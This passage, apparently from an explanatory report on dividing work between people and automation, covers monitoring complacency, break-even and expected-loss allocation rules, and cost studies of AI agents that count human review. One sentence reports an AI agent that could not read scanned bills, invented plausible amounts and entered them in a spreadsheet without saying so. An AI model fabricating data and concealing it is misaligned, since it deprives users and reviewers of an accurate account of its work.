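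One result from 1993 qualifies Bainbridge's claim. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very efficiently, however reliable the program was. The difficulty came from having other work to do, at least in half-hour sessions with frequent malfunctions. Those conditions are much easier than in a control room, where a failure may come once in months. Feigh and Pritchett nevertheless regard the wider evidence as consistent, and cite experiments by Lee and Moray (1992) and Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) to conclude that people monitor automation poorly. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

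In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how 36 people checked code written by an AI agent. Each person had six short programming tasks, and could read, change and run the agent's code before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the automatic checks, so the fault was obvious. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The experimenters had explained that passing did not guarantee correct code.

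Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. A participant who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund would have found the error, because the balance should have been zero.

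Unlike the people in the flight simulation, these participants had no second task competing for their attention. Their difficulty was closer to the one Bainbridge described in checking a computer's decisions, because they had to know what correct work would look like without having done it themselves. Self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier code had done.

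An obvious failure may have made participants more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The overall fix rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% in one task and 8% in another.

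People may also be more lenient toward a machine's errors than toward a colleague's. In *Why Do Experts Miss AI's Errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The experiment involved 1,300 teachers, as The Educator reported in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger under the AI label.

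### Tesla's Model 3 line

Designers can also apply the rule too eagerly and automate functions that machines perform badly. In April 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that humans were underrated. He had boasted less than a year earlier that robots would give the company an advantage over established carmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*.

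Tesla had planned to build 2,500 Model 3 cars a week by the end of March but managed 2,020 (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). The company scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts that did not work. It also removed the "flufferbot", a robot that only placed fiberglass mats on battery packs. Live Science reported that the robot was bad at this and held up production. In an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Musk called the attempt ridiculous because machines are not good at picking up pieces of fluff.

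Musk blamed the automation and also the decision to put too much new technology into the car at once. Tesla did not give up on robots. Three days after Musk's admission, Jenkins (2018) reported in *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time* that the company was pausing the line to improve its automation. There is no evidence that Tesla's engineers had adopted leftover allocation as a policy, but the flufferbot shows what can go wrong when designers answer "can a machine do this?" with a forecast. Tesla found out quickly because a robot that drops mats stops the line, and people could take over without special skill. But designers who overestimate an operator's ability to watch a reliable machine may not find out until the machine fails.

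### Where the rule works

Some functions leave people no time to act. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in a pressurized water nuclear reactor, require a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. A comparison would also favor the machine here, but designers do not need one if no person could respond in time.

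Inagaki describes a computer in combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is imminent. If the pilot does not respond strongly enough, the computer takes control and flies the maneuver. This allocation is not static, because the pilot keeps the function only while there is time to use it. But it depends on the same judgment as the leftover rule, that a machine should act where it can and a person might not.

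Danger is another reason to automate whatever a machine can do. According to the journal article *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most allocation methods treat workers' health and safety as a secondary factor, to be considered after comparing abilities. Strict comparison allocation would give a dangerous function to a person who is slightly better at it, while the leftover rule would give it to the machine if the machine is good enough. But the leftover rule protects people only by accident, because it also gives them every dangerous function that machines cannot yet perform.

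Automation can also remove a source of human error. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, although both carried a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding a collision. One crew descended as instructed, but the other also descended despite being instructed to climb. If the system had flown both aircraft, they would have moved apart. But Inagaki's account implies that pilots could then no longer disregard the system when they were sure it was wrong.

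Partial automation often moves errors elsewhere. In 1992 the pilots of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had not selected the right mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. The computer followed its settings correctly, but the crew still had to choose those settings and made the mistake there. Leftover allocation is safest when it leaves people nothing to do. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is simple and cheap to stop, since nobody then has to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so somebody has to fly it if the automation cuts out.

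## How does economic allocation decide, and which costs does it count?

Under economic allocation, designers leave a function to people if a machine would cost more, whereas under leftover allocation they would automate it even if the machine cost ten times as much. The result of economic allocation depends on which costs the designers count. Several recent comparisons of AI with human workers include the price of running the AI but leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its work.

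### The break-even volume

Inagaki defines the aim as the lowest total cost of developing and operating the system. A machine usually needs a large payment at the start and then costs little per case, while a person costs about the same for every case. The machine therefore pays for itself only after a certain number of cases, the break-even volume:

- Cost per case = running cost + (error rate × loss per error)
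- Break-even volume = machine's fixed cost ÷ (person's cost per case − machine's cost per case)

If the machine's cost per case is as high as the person's, or higher, the machine never pays for itself.

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to automate claims sorting. The machine would cost $120,000 to buy and install. A clerk costs $2.00 a claim and missorts 2% of claims, while the machine would cost $0.40 a claim and missort 5%.

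| Loss per error | Clerk's cost per claim | Machine's cost per claim | Saving per claim | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.60 | 75,000 claims |
| $30 | $2.60 | $1.90 | $0.70 | About 171,000 claims |
| $60 | $3.20 | $3.40 | None | Never |

For every hundred claims, the machine saves $160 in running costs but makes three more errors than the clerk. If each error costs more than about $53, the extra errors outweigh the saving.

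Designers then compare the break-even volume with the work they expect during the machine's life. If this insurer handles 30,000 claims a year and the machine lasts five years, the machine will sort 150,000 claims. That is enough to justify automating if errors cost nothing, but too few if each error costs $30. An insurer with ten times as many claims would automate in both cases. Two companies can therefore apply the rule correctly to the same function and machine and reach opposite allocations.

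### Misses and false alarms

A single cost per error may be enough for sorting claims, but it works less well for monitoring equipment, where missing a real failure usually costs far more than raising a false alarm. For this case, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion based on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To apply it, designers need the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the automation, the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the probability that a failure is present.

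If right decisions cost nothing, the comparison reduces to one sum for each performer:

- Expected loss per check = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability of a failure at any one check. In a hypothetical plant, a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $100.

| | Misses | False alarms | Expected loss if 1 check in 1,000 involves a failure | Expected loss if 1 check in 100 does |
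|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 1% | $2.00 | $10.99 |
| Automation | 2% | 5% | $5.20 | $6.95 |

The person is the better choice when failures are rare, because the automation's false alarms then cost more than the person's misses. The automation becomes the better choice when about one check in 200 involves a failure. The error rates of both are the same in either case, so designers could not make this decision from error rates alone.

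Sheridan and Parasuraman do not include wages or the price of the equipment in their list of inputs, but designers can add them to get a break-even formula with two kinds of error. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A company that could not survive a single miss has reason to want an alternative, because expected value is an average.

### The economists' version

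Economists use much the same rule to explain how work is divided across a whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that firms allocate to labor or to capital, which includes machines and software. In this kind of model, each task goes to whichever can complete it more cheaply:

- Machine, if hourly cost of the machine ÷ its output per hour < hourly wage ÷ the worker's output per hour

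A clerk who earns $30 an hour and sorts 15 claims an hour costs $2.00 a claim. A machine that costs $12 an hour to run and sorts 30 claims an hour costs $0.40 a claim. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) points out that a task can pass to a machine because the machine has become cheaper or because it performs better, and comparing costs per claim does not distinguish between the two. The same paper dates the idea of production as task allocation to at least 1951, also the year of the Fitts list.

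A designer usually takes wages as given, but in the economists' model they depend on how tasks are allocated. In that model, automating a group's tasks lowers that group's relative wage, and some borderline tasks then return to the group because its labor has become cheaper (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025, *Tasks At Work*). People can therefore keep some tasks even if machines are faster at all of them.

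In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) show that firms may automate tasks of intermediate complexity and leave the simplest to people. This happens when low-skill wages are low and machines are expensive to use for simple work. A minimum wage makes it less likely. Inagaki, looking at the operator's side, similarly concludes that a person gets a very monotonous task if it costs too much to automate. He compares the result to Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on a conveyor belt in *Modern Times*.

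Economists use the model to predict what firms will do, and its predictions can be accurate even when the allocation isn't good for the people who operate the system.

### What firms could afford to automate

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to computer vision, which is used for tasks such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They identified 420 tasks in US occupations that a vision system might perform, surveyed people familiar with the tasks about the accuracy required, and estimated the cost of a system that accurate. They then checked whether each firm had enough of the work to reach the break-even volume, which they call the minimum viable scale.

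Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year. They judged this to be far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining the system.

Only 23% of the wages firms paid for vision tasks were for work worth automating, although 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, according to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. Most of the gap came from the expense of adapting a general system to each firm's task.

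Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the system would match human workers in quality, so their comparison leaves out errors. They counted accuracy as part of the system's cost, because a more accurate system needs more data and training. They spread the costs over a five-year life, discounted future costs at 5% a year and expected computing to become 22% cheaper each year. These 2024 estimates are for systems that each firm would train for itself, so they are of little use for judging the cost of using a general AI model today.

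Several of the same researchers later dropped the assumption that a firm must automate a task completely or not at all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm builds its own system. This percentage is lower than the earlier one, but the two come from different models, so the difference does not mean that automation has become less attractive. Most of the saving in the newer estimate comes from partial automation. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good, so firms often do best to accept less accuracy and have people finish the work.

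The insurer example shows why. Suppose 80% of claims are easy and 20% are hard. The machine gets 1% of easy claims and 21% of hard ones wrong, an average of 5%. The clerk gets 1% and 6% wrong, an average of 2%. If the machine examines every claim but passes the hard ones to the clerk, running costs are $0.80 a claim and the error rate stays at 2%. At $60 an error, the total is $2.00 a claim, compared with $3.20 for the clerk alone and $3.40 for the machine alone. The machine, which could never pay for itself on its own, now does so after 100,000 claims. This works only if the machine can tell which claims are hard, and if hard claims don't take the clerk much longer than easy ones.

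Li and colleagues also find that far more automation is worth its cost when many firms share one system, because each bears a small part of the fixed cost. If a hundred insurers split the $120,000 and each error cost $30, each insurer would break even after about 1,700 claims. If each error cost $60, sharing would not make it worthwhile to have the machine sort every claim, because the insurers would still lose money on each claim.

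### AI agents and the price of checking

General AI models have made the fixed cost of automation small for many office tasks. The cost per case now matters most, and much of it is human time.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks in the public set, an expert's work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. The study calculated the saving in three ways. The first compares only the cost of running the model with the cost of the expert. In the second, an expert reviews one attempt by the model and does the whole task if the attempt is not good enough. In the third, the model can make repeated attempts, and the expert reviews each one.

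| Model | Tasks on which graders preferred its work | How many times cheaper, with no review | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A figure below 1 means that the expert working alone was cheaper. With GPT-5, one attempt cost less than a dollar and the review cost $86. The expert still had to do the task 61% of the time, which added an average of $220. The total of about $307 is only 15% less than the $361 cost of the expert working alone. The review costs about 24% of that $361, so a single attempt saves money only if the model succeeds on more than roughly one task in four. GPT-4o cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-5, but it did not succeed often enough to save money.

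Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge omissions that favor each side. They do not count catastrophic mistakes, which favors the models. They also favor the expert by leaving out the cost of reviewing the expert's work, although a supervisor would often review it, and by assuming that this work is always acceptable.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 freelance workers and four AI agent systems doing 16 computer-based tasks, such as analyzing data and designing a web page. The workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents needed 88.3% less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and the prices include failed tasks.

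The agent prices don't include the cost of human checking, though Wang and colleagues note that people may still need to verify the work. Some failures would have been hard to spot. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

The same study gives a hint of how much time checking can add. Some of the workers chose to use AI tools. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who had it do the entire task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. The 17.7% figure is weak evidence because the reported proportions imply only about three such cases, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these workers were also less skilled.

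*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of 690 workplace tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. As agents improve, reviewers find fewer failures for the same amount of checking. If one task in forty fails, someone has to review about forty results to find one failure, so reviewing everything is worthwhile only if an undetected failure costs more than forty reviews.

Newer studies still differ in whether they count the cost of human review. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the AI model GLM 5.2 on the 220 public GDPval tasks. Another AI model graded the results, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 results. When GLM 5.2's work matched or beat the expert's, they credited it with the expert's pay for the task. They gave failed work no value and subtracted the cost of running the AI for every task. The net gain averaged $72.27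 a task, but they left out the cost of human review, and in practice someone has to find out which results failed. The average review in GDPval cost $86, which would more than cancel the gain, although the two averages weight occupations differently.

Zeinali and colleagues then compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI themselves. These experts took about 23% less time than unaided ones, including time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's output, and their work was harder to match. The gain from full automation was 70% smaller when measured against them than against unaided experts. A designer who compares a machine only with an unaided person may therefore overestimate what the machine saves.

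When researchers count errors and supervision, the cheapest machine is often a poor choice. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams of people and agents. Teams with medium- or high-capability agents cost less than all-human teams in almost every scenario, but low-capability agents offered no consistent advantage. Better agents cost more to run, but they introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision. Still, 65% of the best teams spent more on developers than on agents. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agent costs, also warns that a cheaper run can raise total spending if it leads to more rework.

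Running costs can also be high. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore quotes an Nvidia vice president who told Axios that his team spent far more on computing than on employees. The team works on deep learning, which probably takes more computing than most office work. But Landymore also cites a report that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget early.

### Which missing costs can designers price?

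Inagaki objects that the rule ignores the people who do the work. A defender could reply that the fault is in how the costs were counted. If designers have left out training, supervision, disasters, lost skill or dull work, they can add them to the cost per case and apply the rule as before. This reply is sound for some of these costs but weak for others.

Training is the easiest cost to add because companies know what they pay for instructors, simulators and hours away from work. But designers have to assign it to the right performer, human or machine. If operators need training to take over from the machine, that training is part of the cost of automating, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that it may be highest for the most reliable machines.

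A supervisor's hours are also easy to price. If the insurer has 100,000 claims a year and pays someone $60,000 a year to watch the machine, that adds $0.60 per claim. If each error costs $30, the saving per claim falls from $0.70 to $0.10, and the break-even volume rises from 171,000 claims to 1.2 million. But if the supervisor catches 40% of the machine's errors, the avoided losses cover the salary.

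Designers cannot get that percentage from payroll records. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that people fixed varied widely from task to task. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes evidence that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment, so designers cannot work out the cost of supervision from the error rate alone. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a cost that rises ever more steeply with thoroughness, because people find obvious errors quickly, while the rest may require an expert or a complete recalculation. The worker must then redo whatever the check finds wrong. A designer could measure this curve for a particular job and put it into the break-even formula.

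The formula can include rare disasters as a probability multiplied by a loss, but designers seldom know the probability. Suppose the insurer's machine has sorted 171,000 claims, just enough to break even at $30 an error, without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, the insurer can be 95% confident only that disasters happen less than about once in 57,000 claims. At that rate, disasters costing $40,000 each would cancel the saving of $0.70 a claim. The insurer therefore cannot tell from this record whether the machine saves money.

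The GDPval results allow a similar rough estimate for AI. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 failed on at most 61% of tasks, so catastrophic failures would make up at most about 1.8% of all tasks. A company that used the work without review would save about $360 a task. At that rate, an average loss of about $20,000 per catastrophic failure would cancel the savings. Such a loss seems plausible in medicine but unlikely for a slide presentation, so a single average for all occupations would not help a designer much.

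Designers can price lost skill indirectly, by working out what it would cost to keep operators practicing. This figure covers preventing the loss, not the damage if nobody practices. That damage depends on how often operators will have to take over and how badly they will then perform, which designers can rarely predict. The saving from automation appears in the first year's accounts, while the loss of skill may not show until years later. Martin and colleagues wrote in 1991 that studies had already documented deskilling among workers whose jobs had been reduced to operating machines.

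Dull work costs a company money to the extent that it leads to resignations, sick leave, mistakes or higher pay. The operator bears any other harm, which doesn't appear in the company's books. Workers also bear the loss of wages, while a firm that replaces its clerks counts the wages it no longer pays them as a saving. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, between 1980 and 2016, the wages of US groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation fell by about 12% relative to other groups.

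Designers could assign dollar values to these losses too, but the result would depend on whose losses they included and who chose the values. Martin and colleagues list job satisfaction and quality of life alongside reliability and profit as goals of automation, and they expect companies, countries and international bodies to bargain over how to balance them.

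## What happens when the three rules are applied to the same functions?

The three rules can divide the same work in three different ways. In the invented control room below, comparison allocation gives every function to the better performer but still leaves the operator with more work than one person can do, because designers compare person and machine on each function separately and don't account for the operator having to perform several at once.

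### One control room, three answers

A small water-treatment plant has one operator on duty and five functions to allocate. The last column shows how much of the operator's attention each function takes during a difficult hour, when the plant needs all five.

| Function | Success rate, person / machine | Yearly cost, person / machine | Share of operator's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Log readings | 97% / 99.9% | $20,000 / $5,000 | 0.2 |
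| B. Adjust chemical dose | 95% / 98% | $30,000 / $40,000 | 0.3 |
| C. Spot odd intake water | 90% / 80% | $25,000 / $60,000 | 0.3 |
| D. Diagnose rare faults | 85% / no machine can do it | $40,000 / none | 0.4 |
| E. Answer alarms | 95% / 90% | $20,000 / $10,000 | 0.4 |

An operator who did everything would have a workload of 1.6, so the designers have to automate something. Under comparison allocation, the machine logs the readings and adjusts the dose, because it succeeds more often at both. Under leftover allocation, it also checks the intake water and answers alarms, provided the designers accept success rates of 80% and 90%. Under economic allocation, it logs readings and answers alarms, the two functions it performs more cheaply.

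| Rule | Machine performs | Operator performs | Yearly cost | Operator's workload | Workload including watching the doser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A, B | C, D, E | $130,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Leftover | A, B, C, E | D | $155,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Economic | A, E | B, C, D | $110,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three rules give the same allocation only for logging readings and diagnosing faults. Leftover allocation costs $45,000 a year more than economic allocation, mostly because the machine that checks intake water is expensive.

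### The function that automation adds

The first workload column covers only the five functions the designers started with. But a wrong dose could harm the plant's customers, so somebody has to watch the automatic doser. Suppose watching it takes 0.3 of the operator's attention, as much as adjusting the dose by hand. Automating the dose then frees no attention, and the workload under comparison allocation rises to 1.4.

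The designers could not have listed this function at the start, because it exists only if the machine adjusts the dose. Feigh and Pritchett call such functions teamwork, and they use taskwork for the functions that the plant needs regardless of who performs them. Teamwork includes giving a machine instructions, passing on information and waiting for another person or machine to finish. Each allocation of the same taskwork creates its own teamwork, which adds to what people and machines have to do.

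Comparison allocation adds more teamwork here because it separates two functions that depend on each other. The operator spots the odd intake water, but the machine sets the dose, so the operator has to give the machine this information and check that the dose changes. Under economic allocation, the operator does both jobs and can use the same information for each. The two functions stay together only because of the automatic doser's price. If it cost $25,000 a year instead of $40,000, economic allocation would separate them too.

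The figures also understate the workload, because they include the work of watching only the doser. If watching the machines that check intake water and answer alarms added 0.2 each, the workload would be 1.1 under leftover allocation and 1.2 under economic allocation. One operator could then not manage the work under any of the three allocations.

### Why the worse performer should sometimes get the function

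Comparison allocation gives alarms to the operator, who succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the machine. If the designers give alarms to the machine anyway, the operator's workload falls from 1.4 to 1.0.

Inagaki makes the general argument through the example of a person who is better than the machine at ten tasks. This person can easily do one of them and probably two at once. With three or four, the person has less spare capacity, and eventually cannot start some tasks at all. It may then make more sense to give a task to a machine that is fairly bad at it than to a person with no capacity left.

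The operator's 95% holds only if there is enough attention for every alarm. As a rough model, suppose success falls in proportion to the shortage of attention. At a workload of 1.4, each function gets about 71% of the attention it needs.

| Function | Machine | Operator with enough attention | Operator at a workload of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Spot odd intake water | 80% | 90% | 64% |
| E. Answer alarms | 90% | 95% | 68% |

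The operator loses the advantage on alarms once the workload passes about 1.06, and on intake water once it passes about 1.13. At 1.4, the machine is better at both, but it should not get both. Once it answers the alarms, the operator has time to check the intake water and again does that better than the machine. Real operators would probably neglect some functions entirely instead of doing all of them a little worse, but they would still lose much of their advantage.

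Designers can choose which function to hand over by comparing how much success they lose for the attention they free. Handing over alarms loses 5 percentage points and frees 0.4 of the operator's attention, or 12.5 points per unit of attention. Handing over intake water loses 10 points and frees 0.3, or about 33 points per unit. Economists call this reasoning comparative advantage. Someone who is better at both of two jobs should give up the one where the loss is smaller for the attention freed. These figures count a missed alarm and missed contamination as equally bad. If a missed alarm were three times as bad, handing over intake water would do less harm per unit of attention freed, but the operator would still have a workload of 1.1.

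Four of the five functions can go to either performer, so there are 16 possible allocations. Only six of them keep the workload at 1.0 or below, and in all six the machine answers the alarms. Comparison allocation cannot produce any of these six if the operator is even slightly better than the machine at answering alarms.

Leftover allocation has the opposite problem. It leaves 0.3 of the operator's attention unused, which is exactly what checking the intake water takes. Giving that function back to the operator would raise its success rate from 80% to 90% and save $35,000 a year. The machine would then perform A, B and E, as it would under comparison allocation once it took over the alarms.

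This corrected allocation costs $120,000 a year. It differs from economic allocation only in the dosing, where the plant pays $10,000 more to raise the success rate from 95% to 98%. The operator now watches a doser instead of adjusting the dose. People are poor at watching reliable machines while they have other work to do, so the plant may gain less than the full three percentage points.

### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

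Feigh and Pritchett worked on a NASA-funded project at the Georgia Institute of Technology to measure effects like these on a flight deck. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* describes 360 simulated flights in which a Boeing 747-400 descended toward Los Angeles airport under four different allocations. A computer model replaced the pilot.

The researchers broke the work into actions, such as setting a target altitude or confirming the next point on the route, and gave each action a duration. They varied how far ahead the simulated pilot planned and whether the pilot could handle three, seven or a practically unlimited number of actions at once. Some flights went as planned. In others, the controller waited too long to permit the descent or changed the route, or the aircraft met an unexpected tailwind.

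| Allocation | The pilot's part in guiding the aircraft | Pilot actions per flight | Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | Functions with a single performer | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Monitors, while the automation receives controllers' instructions directly | 543 | 3 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs the flight computer | 544 | 2 | 71% | 0.22 |
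| Mixed | Sets targets for altitude and speed, while the computer follows the route | 902 | 1 | 67% | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | Sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, which the autopilot follows | 773 | 0 | 76% | 1.03 |

The counts of pilot actions come from flights with practically no limit on simultaneous actions. Pilots were busiest under the mixed allocation, although it automates more than the mostly manual one. They still had to set the vertical targets and also had to monitor the automated route. In the two more automated allocations, pilots performed fewer actions, but most were monitoring. When Johnson added up how long the actions took, the only significant difference was between the highly automated and mixed allocations, so the most automated allocation did not occupy the pilot for significantly less time than the least automated one.

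Some of the monitoring arose because the pilot remained responsible for functions that the automation performed. The plant operator watches the doser for the same reason. Simulated pilots who reached their limit dropped monitoring first, so they neglected the automation when they were busiest. They did this because the researchers had given monitoring a low priority, so the result shows what would follow if real pilots behaved the same way. That is plausible, but the simulation could not test it.

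The share of functions with a single performer is a measure of coherence. It fell from 71% to 67% when the automation began receiving controllers' instructions, because pilots still had to confirm the messages and change radio frequencies. The measure is crude because it depends on how the researchers divided the work into 21 functions, and a single function accounts for four or five percentage points.

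The last column shows how often the automation interrupted a checklist or briefing. This happened about once per flight in the two more manual allocations and about once every five flights in the others. Much of the difference probably came from warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast, since the computer kept closer to the target speed than the pilot did. The more automated allocations required more watching but caused fewer interruptions, and designers would have to decide which matters more.

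The allocation made no clear difference to the engine thrust used or the time to land. Its effect on how many altitude and speed restrictions the aircraft violated depended on the scenario. When permission to descend came late, the more manual allocations led to fewer violations, because the flight computer had a preset limit on its rate of descent that the simulated pilot did not notice. The more automated allocations led to fewer violations in the tailwind, because the computer corrected the flight path continuously.

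Johnson mainly wanted to find out whether the measures could detect problems already described in the literature, and they did. Experiments with real pilots would be needed to measure how large those problems are. Johnson did not set out to compare the three classical rules, though the highly automated allocation is close to what leftover allocation would produce.

### When one bad task spoils the rest

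The economists' model of task allocation treats each task separately. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead multiplies the qualities of the tasks, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

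In a made-up job with two tasks, the quality of the worker's work on each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and a machine can do either task at a quality of 0.4.

| Tasks automated | Quality of first task | Quality of second task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Comparison allocation would automate neither task, because the worker's 0.5 is higher than the machine's 0.4. Leftover allocation would automate both if 0.4 were good enough. The best choice is to automate one, even though the machine is worse at it. A designer who tested automating each task separately would find that either change raises output from 0.25 to 0.40, but making both changes would reduce output to 0.16, less than with no automation.

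Gans and Goldfarb call task-by-task reasoning incomplete because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if the machines improve gradually. Partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Forecasts that add up the automation risk of each task will therefore overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

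The same multiplication makes overload in the control room look much worse. Assume that on a bad day the water stays safe only if all five functions succeed, and that failures are independent. If the operator could give every function full attention, comparison allocation would keep the water safe 71% of the time. At a workload of 1.4, the rough model above puts the figure at 26%, even if the doser still succeeds 98% of the time. If the machine answers the alarms, the figure is 67%.

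### When a machine does several steps in a row

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work that consists of steps in a fixed order. If AI performs a single step, a person has to give it instructions and check the result. If AI performs several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last one. When the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore:

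- Time for one round of instructing and checking ÷ probability that every step in the chain succeeds

In one of their examples, a job has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | AI success rate | Expected human time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

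If each step is allocated separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. But if AI does all three, the person spends only 4 units per attempt. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so on average it takes 3.9 attempts and 15.6 units. AI should therefore do the second step, even though it fails 70% of the time and a person would need about half as much time for it. If a person did the second step, the first would need its own check or have to be done by hand, and either would take at least 25 units.

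Even the order of the steps can change the best allocation. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are adjacent, the fastest arrangement gives both to AI and takes about 24 units. Each of the three classical rules would allocate the steps the same way in both cases, because the functions are identical.

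They looked for the same pattern in data on how people use AI at work. AI performed neighboring steps more often than chance would predict, and it was more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it also performed the steps on either side. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered. A language model had to supply the order of the tasks for most occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence is consistent with the chain model but doesn't prove it, since people may use AI for neighboring steps because those steps involve the same software.

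The savings depend heavily on the final check. In the basic model, checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues argue that longer checks would not remove the advantage as long as the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately. But the model also assumes that the person recognizes a wrong result, which participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often failed to do. The control room has such a chain if the machine logs the readings and then uses them to adjust the dose. If a sensor is wrong, the dose will still match the log, and an operator who compares only those two will not notice the error.

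## What happens when conditions change during operation?

A static allocation that is right on average can still be wrong for part of every day, because whether the person or the machine performs a function better can change with fatigue, time pressure, workload and surroundings. Moving functions between them during operation can correct this, but every handover has a downside. In experiments, occasional switches have helped people who would otherwise watch a machine all the time, while frequent or badly triggered switches have made performance worse.

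### When the better performer changes

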